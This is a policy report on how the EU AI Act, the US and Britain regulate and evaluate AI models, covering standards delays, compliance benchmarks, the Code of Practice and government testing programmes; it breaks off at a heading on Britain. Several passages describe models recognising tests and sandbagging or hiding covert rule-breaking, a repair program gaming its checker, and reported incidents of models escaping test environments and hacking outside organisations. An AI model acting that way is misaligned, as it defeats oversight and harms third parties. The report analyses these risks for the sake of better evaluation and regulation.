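CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act. In 2023, before the Act was final, the Commission formally requested standards by April 2025. That month, the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which covers the committee's work, warned readers to expect delays. The Commission amended its request in 2025 and, according to CEN and CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*, pressed them to deliver the "long-overdue" texts.

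In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took what they called an exceptional and temporary step (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). Normally a draft goes out for comment and a first vote, the committee revises it, and the members vote again. For the AI standards, a draft that did well in the first vote could skip the second, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next edition. This saved time, but the first edition could contain flaws that commenters had already pointed out.

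In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the duties until it decided that companies had adequate standards or other guidance, with final deadlines if it never did. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* explains that companies would then have had six months to a year to comply, depending on the type of system. Parliament voted for fixed dates instead, by 569 to 45 in March 2026, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports. Fixed dates are easier to plan for and prevent delays in writing standards from holding up the law, but the duties may start before the standards are ready.

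The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), made these changes:

| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, education and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to the regulation, the delay was mainly because standards and other guidance were late, and so were the national authorities and arrangements for assessing products. Starting on time would therefore have made compliance much more expensive.

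The delay has a lasting effect because the duties generally don't apply to systems on the market before they take effect. If the company sells its CV-screening tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same version without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The postponement gives companies 16 more months to bring hiring tools to market under this exemption. Many AI products change so often that the exemption may not last. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

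These duties haven't taken effect, so they haven't blocked any systems. Some companies may have delayed products while waiting to learn what the standards would require, but the regulation contains no figures on this.

### The first standard is about management

The first standard written for the Act, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. It sets out how a company should organise the work of building and maintaining high-risk AI, including who is responsible and what records to keep. CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says the standard "changes everything", because a company could follow it closely and still sell a CV-screening tool that overlooks qualified women. The standard also doesn't create the presumption of compliance until the Commission has reviewed it and cited it in the Official Journal.

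Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, lists 18 documents that JTC 21 had published by that month and 35 that it was still working on. The drafts included those on risk management, bias, the quality of datasets, cybersecurity, logging, transparency and human oversight. The company selling the CV-screening tool therefore had a European standard for its management system but not for the bias tests in the example.

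### Who decides what is fair?

Choosing between the measures in the CV example is partly a moral decision. An employer might want software to shortlist men and women at equal rates, or to shortlist the same share of qualified men as of qualified women. When a larger share of one group is qualified, even perfect software can't do both. If the private committee writing the standard picks one measure, it settles a question about discrimination. If it leaves the choice to companies, two tools could follow the same standard and treat women very differently.

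Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work on the standards. In its sample of people involved, 16% came from universities and 9% from civil society, according to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. The committee doesn't publish its full membership, so outsiders can't tell how typical the sample is.

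The European Trade Union Confederation made a related complaint at a seminar held by CEN and CENELEC (2026), saying that only "professional" standard-setters could afford to take part. National standards bodies cast the votes, and the unions don't have an expert in each of the 34 member organisations. Unions can issue a formal opinion on a draft, but the confederation said this right has "limited teeth".

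The Commission replied that standard-setting is a private, consensus-based activity whose results it supervises. Seven of its officials are registered as observers on the committee. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The committee has a group working on inclusiveness, and CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on how they have involved small companies and civil society. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that doesn't reflect the law, and national governments or the European Parliament can object once it is cited.

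This is a reasonable answer to the charge that industry can write whatever it likes, but it is less convincing on values. The Commission said it had no power to interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard followed the law and the proper procedure. The law doesn't say which measure of fairness to use, so the Commission might have no grounds for rejecting one that suits the companies. It had also told the campaigners that the department responsible held no documents showing who the experts worked for, which makes it harder to judge whether the committee is balanced.

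The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case in November without finding maladministration, but its *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records a request for more openness. The EESC, an EU advisory body, insists in *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* that standards remain technical tools and do not regulate workers' rights. That would be hard to achieve with a standard on bias in hiring, since any useful version will affect who gets an interview.

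### Turning the Act into benchmarks

In 2024, before the committee had finished its standards, Guldimann and colleagues published *COMPL-AI*, which translated the Act into tests for language models. They started with six principles behind the law: human oversight, robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, and social and environmental well-being. They derived technical requirements from these principles and, where they could, matched the requirements to 27 benchmarks. For example, to test fairness they looked for benchmarks that reveal prejudice in a model's answers.

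The researchers tested 12 well-known models. None did well on everything, and the weaknesses were most noticeable in robustness, safety, diversity and fairness. They also found gaps in the tests. They had no suitable tool for measuring explainability, because nobody could reliably check whether an explanation of a large model's answer was correct. Their copyright test looked for memorised passages from particular books, so it could miss copying from anything else.

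The mapping made a vague law concrete enough to criticise, but it had the same weaknesses as the existing benchmarks it used, such as BBQ, whose accuracy scores are a doubtful measure of bias. *COMPL-AI* tested general language models, and a CV-screening tool built on a high-scoring model could still be unfair because of the instructions or data its developer added.

### Can a language model judge compliance?

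A company must also show that its file satisfies the law. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could assess such files. Real files are rarely public, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 120 excerpts about fictional high-risk systems with eight uses, including hiring, firing, credit scoring and emergency dispatch. They told it to make about a third of the excerpts compliant and to build violations into the rest. Each excerpt covered one of five articles of the Act: risk management, data, logging, human oversight, or accuracy and robustness.

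Six people with legal training, from law students to qualified lawyers, rated each excerpt's chance of complying from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), with three of them rating each excerpt. Ten language models then rated the same excerpts, and the researchers compared their ratings with the median human rating.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, came closest to the human ratings. It was within one point of the median on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts, and its agreement score was 0.863, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The weakest model, o3 mini, scored 0.624 and rated 54% of the excerpts higher than the humans did and 2% lower. Asking another model, GPT-4o, to be harsh lowered its ratings but made them match the humans' less well overall.

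The human raters didn't agree especially well. Their agreement score was 0.651, on a different measure with a similar scale, and the researchers considered this too low for strong conclusions. Two raters accounted for much of the disagreement, one consistently strict and the other lenient. For one credit-scoring excerpt, the three ratings were 1, 5 and 5. A model can match the median of such ratings and still be wrong about the law, particularly when no court or harmonised standard has settled what it requires.

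Average disagreement was highest on the articles about data and about accuracy and robustness. These are two of the requirements that depend most on measurement, and legal training doesn't cover how representative a dataset has to be.

*AIReg-Bench* is useful for checking automated reviewers before a company or regulator relies on them. But its excerpts were fictional, so the benchmark can't show whether a reviewer would detect invented results or a poor test from a real company. The readers found most of the excerpts plausible, though real files are longer and messier.

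Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, go further and propose software that would keep an AI system compliant as it changes. One program, the "Inspector", examines the system's data, logs, documents and test results, and reports any violation and its location to a second program, the "Mechanic". The Mechanic then attempts a repair, such as cleaning a dataset or retraining a model, and the cycle repeats until the Inspector finds no violation.

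In the CV example, the Inspector might report that one dataset contains too many errors and name the provision it violates. The Mechanic couldn't work out what to repair from a single overall score, such as the one *COMPL-AI* produces. The Inspector would also need complete and current information and a way to verify facts supplied by other companies. Verifying those facts is still an open research problem. Marino and Lane consider wrongly approving a system the worst mistake, though unnecessary repairs can also do harm.

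The two programs, the Inspector and the Mechanic, don't yet exist in the form proposed. Automation might reduce the cost of compliance, but someone would still have to set a standard for how many errors the Inspector should allow. The Mechanic might also learn to pass the Inspector's tests without improving the system, just as companies can train a chatbot on familiar test questions.

### Did the law ask for too much?

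Critics see the delay as evidence that the Act demanded more than companies could deliver. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act asks too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendment postponed the problem without fixing it. Research gives her some support. *COMPL-AI* found no sound test for explainability, and people with legal training disagreed about what counted as adequate data. The first finished standard also fits her argument, because it covers management, which doesn't require anyone to measure what an AI system does.

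But missing science explains at most part of the delay. Programmers have kept logs for decades, yet the logging standard was still a draft in July 2026. An international committee had already published standards on data quality, treating bias in some kinds of machine learning, and assessing the robustness of neural networks. The Europeans had to adapt this material to a new law and get many national bodies to agree, which takes time even when the technical problem is easy. The national authorities were also late, for reasons unrelated to measurement.

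The international committee began work in 2017, before the Commission proposed the Act, and had published 44 standards by July 2026, so supporters of the Act can't claim that nobody would have started without a legal duty. But the law clearly directed some of the work. JTC 21 began drafting for the Act while it was still a proposal, and EN 18286 has the Act in its title. *COMPL-AI* and *AIReg-Bench* were designed around its requirements. So far, this work has mostly organised existing tests and checked documents, and has produced few new ways to measure whether a system is accurate or fair.

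The Act also encourages better tests by requiring countries to set up "sandboxes", in which companies can develop and test AI under a regulator's supervision before selling it. *Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) points out that the Act expects regulators to learn from these trials and even to recommend changes to the law. Sandboxes could supply evidence that a committee lacks, such as how a bias test performs on real applicants. But the amendment also gave countries until August 2027 to open them, only four months before the duties for hiring software begin. Unless some open much earlier, the first standards will lack most of that evidence.

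## The EU's duty to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models started in August 2025 as planned, although the EU postponed many of its rules for high-risk systems because the standards were late. Developers of the most capable models must use methods that reflect the state of the art to evaluate them for "systemic risks", such as helping someone build a biological weapon. The law doesn't supply the tests, but the duty has led to a detailed description of a good evaluation and about €9 million in public contracts for new evaluations. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duty only on 2 August 2026, and lawyers already disagree about whether it covers tests run before a model goes on sale.

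### Who has to test, and for what

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. Signing it is voluntary, and companies may show compliance in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) reports that most leading Western AI companies signed, but Meta did not.

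The evaluation rules are in the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online. Independent experts led the drafting and took comments from AI companies, civil society and other experts. They assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the chapter, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years.

Signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and large-scale manipulation of people. They must also look for other risks, such as those to public health.

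### What the Code asks of an evaluation

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model could help criminals break into computer systems. Under the safety chapter, it first describes how this might happen, for example if a gang used the model to find an unknown flaw in popular software. The company then chooses evaluations that suit the scenario, such as hacking tasks or a study comparing what people can do with and without the model. It must also let testers explore freely, because a fixed list of tasks won't reveal an ability that nobody thought of.

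The evaluations need "high scientific and technical rigour". This means the result must be accurate within the test (internal validity), so the company should use enough tasks and keep the answers out of the training data. The result must also be a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test (external validity), and other researchers must be able to reproduce it. This standard is demanding, since few of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed even came with uncertainty estimates.

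A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because testers gave it poor instructions, too little time or no tools. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability. The Code requires state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what realistic attackers could achieve.

Elicitation can change a score a lot. If a model completes a hacking task on 20% of attempts, it will score 20% on a test that allows one attempt, but 67% on a test that allows five independent attempts and counts any success. The second score is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying. At least one company reported five-attempt results in its weapons evaluations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). But there is no settled method. Britain's AI Security Institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and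 says current methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks.

The company must also give its testers enough computing power, staff and time. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most risks. Testers should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, since a model that refuses to help with hacking may still be able to.

### Outside evaluators, with two exceptions

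Signatories must also have qualified outsiders evaluate the model. These evaluators can't depend on the company financially, and the company may not store or analyse their test questions or the model's answers without permission. This restriction addresses a weakness of most outside testing of commercial models, in which the developer can see every question.

A company doesn't need outside evaluators if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk, and the company must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. The earlier model can have gone on sale before the Code existed, even if it never went through the full process. This exception should mostly apply to smaller models, since a company's new flagship will usually score higher than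 its predecessor.

The other exception applies when a company searches early and can't find a qualified evaluator. The chapter's example of an adequate search is a public call lasting 20 business days. If the search fails, the company may release the model without outside testing, as long as it accounts for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The exception keeps a shortage of evaluators from blocking releases, but it also means companies lose little if the shortage continues.

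### The Model Report

The company puts its results in a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In the report, the company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable, how it ran and scored each evaluation, and how it elicited the model's abilities. It must also include any available reports by the outside evaluators, or explain why there were none.

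The company also has to provide at least five random examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five examples are enough to reveal a problem that affects most of a test, but can easily miss a less common one. If a software bug spoiled 10% of the attempts, five random examples would include a spoiled one only 41% of the time, and it would take 29 examples to raise that to 95%. The AI Office can ask for more examples, but it may not know that it needs them.

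The report is due by the time the model goes on sale, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office trusts the company and has an interim version. The company decides whether the risk is acceptable, and it has promised not to release the model if it isn't. The Code therefore doesn't require a regulator's approval before sale, unlike the rules for cars.

The public sees at most a summary, but the AI Office will receive full reports from several competing companies and can compare their methods. If two companies get very different results from similar models, one of them may be using a weak test.

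### No fixed questions and no pass mark

Under the EU's Code, each company sets its own risk levels, which must be measurable, and adds a safety margin for errors such as failing to elicit a model's full capabilities. The Code doesn't set a number of test questions or a pass mark, whereas China's chatbot rules set both.

The Code also requires a company to update its Model Report if better evaluation methods suggest that its assessment was materially wrong. A university researcher who publishes a harder hacking test could oblige several companies to reconsider their models. No one has to amend a law or a standard first, which is a big advantage when developers replace models within months.

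But companies and regulators may disagree about what the state of the art is. The chapter defines it as the forefront of research and technology, beyond "best practice" (the methods that developers of these models accept as best). A company could argue in good faith that a promising new test is still too unreliable to count. American drug companies faced similar uncertainty until the FDA defined an adequate trial, and the AI Office hasn't had time to settle the question in the same way.

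### Nine million euros for new evaluations

The AI Office needed evaluations of its own to check what companies told it. In 2025 it announced a tender for outside help worth €9,080,000, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, lists the budgets for five of the six contracts:

| Risk | Budget |
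|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | €2 million |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | €1.8 million |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| Broader risks to society | €1.2 million |

That leaves about €1.08 million for the sixth contract, which isn't tied to one risk. The contractors are supposed to hold workshops with the AI Office, model how harm could occur and propose thresholds. According to the tender notice, they will also build evaluation tools that only the Commission can use. This restriction should make it harder for companies to train a model on the test.

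A consortium led by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, won the weapons contract. It will supply the AI Office with threat models, benchmarks and assessments of leading models (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*). SecureBio (2026), a consortium member, is developing the biological evaluations.

The law caused this work, since the AI Office commissioned it to enforce the Act. But Europe may not have needed a legal duty to get it. SecureBio had already won a contract for similar evaluations from the American government, which had no such law. The EU's funding is also modest. METR's investigation of a single incident involving OpenAI's agents used about $400,000 in computing credits, nearly a fifth of the EU's whole budget for studying loss of control.

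Others have started to use the Code as a template. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a company's written safety policy could look like, based mainly on the Code. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the rule on outside evaluators with the practices of eight companies, three of them Chinese. These documents make it easier to see what a company has left out, but they don't provide a new way to measure risk.

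### How much testing is enough?

A company could spend millions testing a model and still miss something, so regulators need a way to decide how much testing is enough. The EU's principle of proportionality already limits what they can demand. A measure must be suitable for its purpose and no more burdensome than an equally effective alternative, and its burdens must not clearly outweigh its benefits.

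Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, apply this principle to AI tests. Several of them work for the AI Office, and others for research groups such as RAND. In their view, a suitable evaluation is realistic, closely tied to the risk, scientifically sound and able to detect differences between models. A test that every model passes, or that every model fails, does not meet the last condition.

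Next, the regulator compares the burden of different evaluations, including computing costs, staff time and interference with the company's business. If two tests provide equally good evidence, it should require only the less burdensome one. If a more burdensome test provides better evidence, the regulator has to judge whether the improvement justifies the burden for that model and company.

The paper illustrates this with three existing tests of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software:

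| Test | What the model faces | Burden | What the result is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Flaws added on purpose, in code that the testers point out | Low | Ruling out danger if the model fails; success proves little |
| BountyBench | A wider range of tasks, in conditions closer to a security expert's work | Higher, because testers must set up several systems | Seeing where in an attack the model gets stuck |
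| CyberGym | A larger and more varied set of flaws, which the model must find and exploit | Apparently the highest | Measuring ability more precisely and realistically |

A regulator could start with the test that takes little effort to run. If a model clearly fails even when testers point it to the flawed code, it probably can't find such flaws unaided, and the testing can stop. If the model succeeds, or if there are other warning signs, the regulator moves to a more demanding test and continues until it is confident enough in its estimate of the risk.

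This is a sensible way to avoid wasting money on weak models, but it won't save much on the strongest ones, because a developer whose agents have already hacked outside organisations won't learn much from an easy hacking test. Mougan and colleagues also admit that nobody can yet measure the value of an evaluation's evidence on a single scale, so the final choice still depends on judgment. Two of them work for SaferAI, another member of the consortium that won the weapons contract, and so have an interest in demand for evaluations, but their method would mostly keep regulators from asking for too much.

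### One summary for many regulators

A developer that sells its model worldwide may have to explain the same tests to several governments. Christoph (2026), in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage*, proposes that the AI Office require a standard summary in every Model Report. It would state:

- which version of the model the evaluators tested
- what access they had, from ordinary use to the model's internal workings
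- how they elicited its abilities
- which statistical tests they used
- which dangers they covered, and the known limitations

A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could read the summary and decide whether the evaluation was good enough under its own rules. Companies could still use different methods. If the European format cost less than preparing a separate report for each country, they would have a reason to use it even where EU law doesn't apply.

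The proposal needs few resources, and it would make weak tests easier to spot. If one company gave evaluators two days and another gave them a month, the difference would be obvious. But a common format can't make a test valid, and a regulator short of staff might accept a tidy summary without questioning the evidence. Christoph also expects some countries with their own AI industries to prefer domestic rules as a way to build local expertise.

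Governments have made some progress on shared guidance. NAAIMES (2026), a network of public AI testing bodies whose ten members include the EU, the United States, Britain and Japan, published advice on automated evaluations. The advice covers how to choose a test, run elicitation experiments and find bugs in the evaluation code. It could help the AI Office judge what is adequate. However, it leaves out tests that rely on human graders, and some countries in the network have no comparable duty.

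### When a model can tell it is being tested

Quick screening tests work only if the model performs as well as it can. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, for example because an email system contains only six messages or a task looks like a well-known benchmark. The model might then behave better than usual, or deliberately do badly to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. A model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, unlike Volkswagen's cars, which were programmed to do so.

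Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models a mixture of tests and real interactions and asked them to identify the tests (*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, 2025). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The human comparison group scored 0.92, though newer models may have closed the gap.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. The researchers trained two OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. In one of them, o3, the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and experiments showed that this belief itself made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement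 may therefore disappear in real use.

A required test can provide much less evidence if models recognise it. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model would sabotage its users' work if it expected to get away with it. A test catches 90% of such models when they can't recognise it, and never flags a harmless one. If the model passes, the chance that it would sabotage work falls from 20% to about 2%. Now suppose that such models recognise the test 80% of the time and behave well whenever they do. The test then catches only 18% of them, and a pass reduces the chance from 20% to 17%, even though the company has done the same work and can submit the same clean result.

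A failing result is still informative, because it shows that a model that sabotages a task in a test can do so and sometimes will. The main danger is treating a pass as proof of safety.

The Code's definition of deception includes a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms, and companies must use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise this risk. They can document how the test differs from real use, vary the setting, and read the model's reasoning for signs that it detected the test. Monitoring after release also helps, much as road tests exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating. But researchers have no technique that reliably shows a model didn't recognise a test.

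### Who gets to design the test?

*AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) argues that AI companies gain power when governments rely on evaluations the companies designed. In other industries, experts and affected groups first agree on a standard, and an evaluation then checks whether a product meets it. AI companies often publish an evaluation first and describe it as if it were a standard. Writing a test for election misinformation or child safety makes the company look like an expert on those subjects, and makes a political question about acceptable harm look like a technical one.

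Companies can also choose among many competing tests, since experts haven't agreed on which are best. Abdu and Jacobs want governments to set meaningful standards before relying on evaluations, and to give the public and experts on particular harms a say in both the standards and the evaluations. They don't think more formal procedures would be enough, because corporations have a history of influencing standards bodies too.

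Their evidence is mostly about how companies and governments talk, largely in the United States. It shows that companies benefit from being treated as neutral experts, but it doesn't show that a regulator approved a dangerous model because of a company's test. Setting standards first can also cause long delays, as the EU found with high-risk AI. Still, the criticism fits part of the Code, because companies choose their own tests and risk levels, and their shared opinion helps define best practice.

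The EU's main protection is that others can check the companies' work. On 1 June 2026, the Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Most work in universities, and all have declared their interests (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*). If the panel finds that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can issue a formal alert that triggers the Commission's investigative powers. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a company (The Next Web, *California is deciding who may verify AI*, 2026).

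The Commission can now test models itself. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the detailed rules, in force since 10 August 2026, on how companies must provide access and how the Commission appoints independent experts. This power and the private tests from the AI Office's contractors give the Commission a way to catch a company that picked an easy benchmark.

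The powers are a good answer to Abdu and Jacobs only if the Commission has the staff to use them. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reported that 40 people in the office worked on AI safety before enforcement began. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 and suggested that the office hire as Britain's AI Security Institute does, with higher pay and much faster recruitment.

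### The first investigations

The Commission's first major case concerns incidents during model testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which considered them inadequate and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews). The Commission's first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

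*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that the Commission may open formal investigations of both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

The companies may have a serious defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a product goes on the market, and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Some lawyers doubt that the law covers such research.

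The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny*, an article about healthcare, describes such testing as a temporary trial outside the laboratory with human participants and official approval. An agent that accidentally escapes from a laboratory and reaches Hugging Face doesn't fit that description well, although Hugging Face is a real-world setting.

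The Code gives the Commission a better argument. Its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, recognise that they should assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release. The chapter bases this on the Act's introductory text. However, a voluntary code can't extend the law, and an introduction carries less weight than an explicit exemption. The case would be easier if a model involved was already on sale, because its developer would then have had a continuing duty to assess its risks, and an escape during testing would be evidence about those risks.

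If the exemption applies, the Commission can examine the evaluation that a company submits with a new model, but may have little power over how safely the company ran it. If the exemption doesn't apply, companies will have to contain their tests more carefully, which could delay some releases. They may also avoid the most realistic hacking tests, which are the most likely to show what a model can do.

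## Government testing without a legal duty in the United States and Britain

The American and British governments also evaluate frontier models before release, but developers take part by choice. The two countries are therefore the closest thing to a comparison group for the EU, where the law requires testing. Government evaluators have examined unreleased models and versions without safeguards, and have helped identify flaws in current AI tests. But developers can limit or withdraw this access, and a change of government can redirect the work.

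### A short-lived duty to report

In 2023 seven leading AI companies promised the White House that they would red-team their models, which means attacking them in a controlled setting to find weaknesses. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 then imposed a temporary legal duty. According to *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026), the order directed the Commerce Department to make developers of high-risk models share their red-team results. It also told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, to write guidance on red-teaming. The government was therefore demanding test results while it was still working out how companies should run the tests.

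The Trump administration rescinded the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. That was too soon to tell whether mandatory reporting would have led to better tests.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its focus from safety towards competitiveness and national security. CAISI kept the testing agreements the institute had announced with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, although MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that it renegotiated them to reflect the new administration's priorities. Ho and colleagues weren't sure what had happened to TRAINS, a group of experts from several agencies who test models for national security risks. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, describes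 the group as active.

Research on everyday uses of AI seems to have fared worse. NIST's ARIA pilot tested seven applications from five organisations, using harmless tasks in place of serious ones. For example, it tested whether an application could avoid revealing the plot of a television programme, as a stand-in for protecting confidential information. The pilot involved 51 red-teamers, 19 field testers and more than 1,500 expert annotations.

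The testers and the experts often disagreed. On one measure of risk, field testers gave an application 5 out of 10 and the experts gave it 3.6, while the experts rated another application riskier than the red-teamers did. A test that relied on either group alone would have missed problems. NIST published these results in November 2025 and planned further rounds, but Ho and colleagues found no public evidence that it was pursuing them.

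### More than 40 evaluations

In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing, including in classified settings. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that companies still hadn't released. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none.

This is better access than most outside researchers get, but the figure of 40 is hard to interpret because NIST didn't say which models CAISI had tested, how it had tested them or what it had found. Forty quick runs of an old benchmark would be less useful than four careful studies. The agreements are also meant to encourage "voluntary product improvements", so a company that receives a worrying result can decide for itself how to respond.

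In June 2026 President Trump went further and signed an executive order that asks companies to give the government their most capable models up to 30 days before wider release. A draft had asked for 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order doesn't create a licensing requirement, and companies can decline to take part, as the law firm Taft notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The CHRO Association, which represents human resources executives, links the administration's renewed interest in testing to Anthropic's Mythos model, which raised fears of large-scale cyberattacks.

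Thirty days is about as long as the 20 business days the EU's Code of Practice suggests for testing most risks, so even a voluntary programme can delay a product. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the government's access period.

A classified benchmark will determine which models qualify for early access. Secrecy protects the questions but also stops outside researchers from checking the benchmark's validity, the way Desai and colleagues checked that of the bias benchmark BBQ.

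In December, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also agreed with the government to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 and to meet January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, as Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The companies are therefore due to hire the auditors before the standards are ready. The accord is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so a company that missed a deadline would risk embarrassment but wouldn't break a law.

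### CAISI's open questions

In December 2025 CAISI published a list of problems that it thinks the science of AI measurement still has to solve. Keller, Steed and Bergman, in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, write that many evaluations don't say precisely what they measured, "much less whether the measurements are valid". Their questions include:

- How well do tests before release predict what happens after release?
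- How can evaluators tell whether a model saw the test questions during training?
- When is it reliable to use one AI system to grade another?
- How should evaluators report uncertainty?
- What should they compare an AI system's performance with?

The question about prediction is the most important for testing laws, because a law that requires testing before release assumes that the results help predict how the model will behave afterwards. The government's own experts list that question as unsettled.

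A 2023 RAND study, cited by Ho and colleagues, found that plans for biological attacks made with a language model's help were no more viable than those made with the internet alone. Without the internet-only group, a detailed plan might have looked like evidence that the model was dangerous. Models have since improved so much that the result is out of date, but evaluators still need the comparison.

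CAISI's list is a research agenda and contains few answers, but it shows that a government body can describe the weaknesses of current tests in detail without the power to compel testing. NIST has also drafted voluntary guidance on benchmark evaluations.

### Tests on unseen data

In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tackles one item on the list, the problem of models that have already seen the questions. Suppose a model can answer 60% of new questions correctly, but it has memorised the answers to a quarter of the questions in a public benchmark. Its score will be

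*25% + (75% × 60%) = 70%*

The model would score about 60% on questions that weren't in its training data. A buyer who relied on the public benchmark would overestimate it and might prefer it to a better model whose training data didn't include the answers.

The new programme, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), keeps its test data away from developers. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, researchers can contribute a dataset and a task and learn from NIST how leading models perform, while developers can submit a model and learn how it compares with its competitors. Both have a reason to join without a law, since researchers get results that would be expensive to produce themselves and developers get a score that customers may trust.

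The programme's main weakness is its small initial scope. It covers models that interpret images as well as text, in quantum science, genomics and video for public safety. NIST warns against assuming that early scores will predict performance elsewhere. The programme cannot replace tests of whether a model can help make a weapon. If a developer runs the model on its own servers, keeping the test questions secret may also depend on the developer's promise not to store them.

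NIST has a good record with this kind of work. It began evaluating automated fingerprint systems in the late 1960s and has since run hundreds of evaluations covering thousands of AI systems, according to its page *SI measurement and evaluation* (which uses "SI", short for "super intelligence", in place of "AI"). Much of this work measured accuracy and robustness, which are easier to define than the danger of a general-purpose model.

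### Britain's fear of losing access

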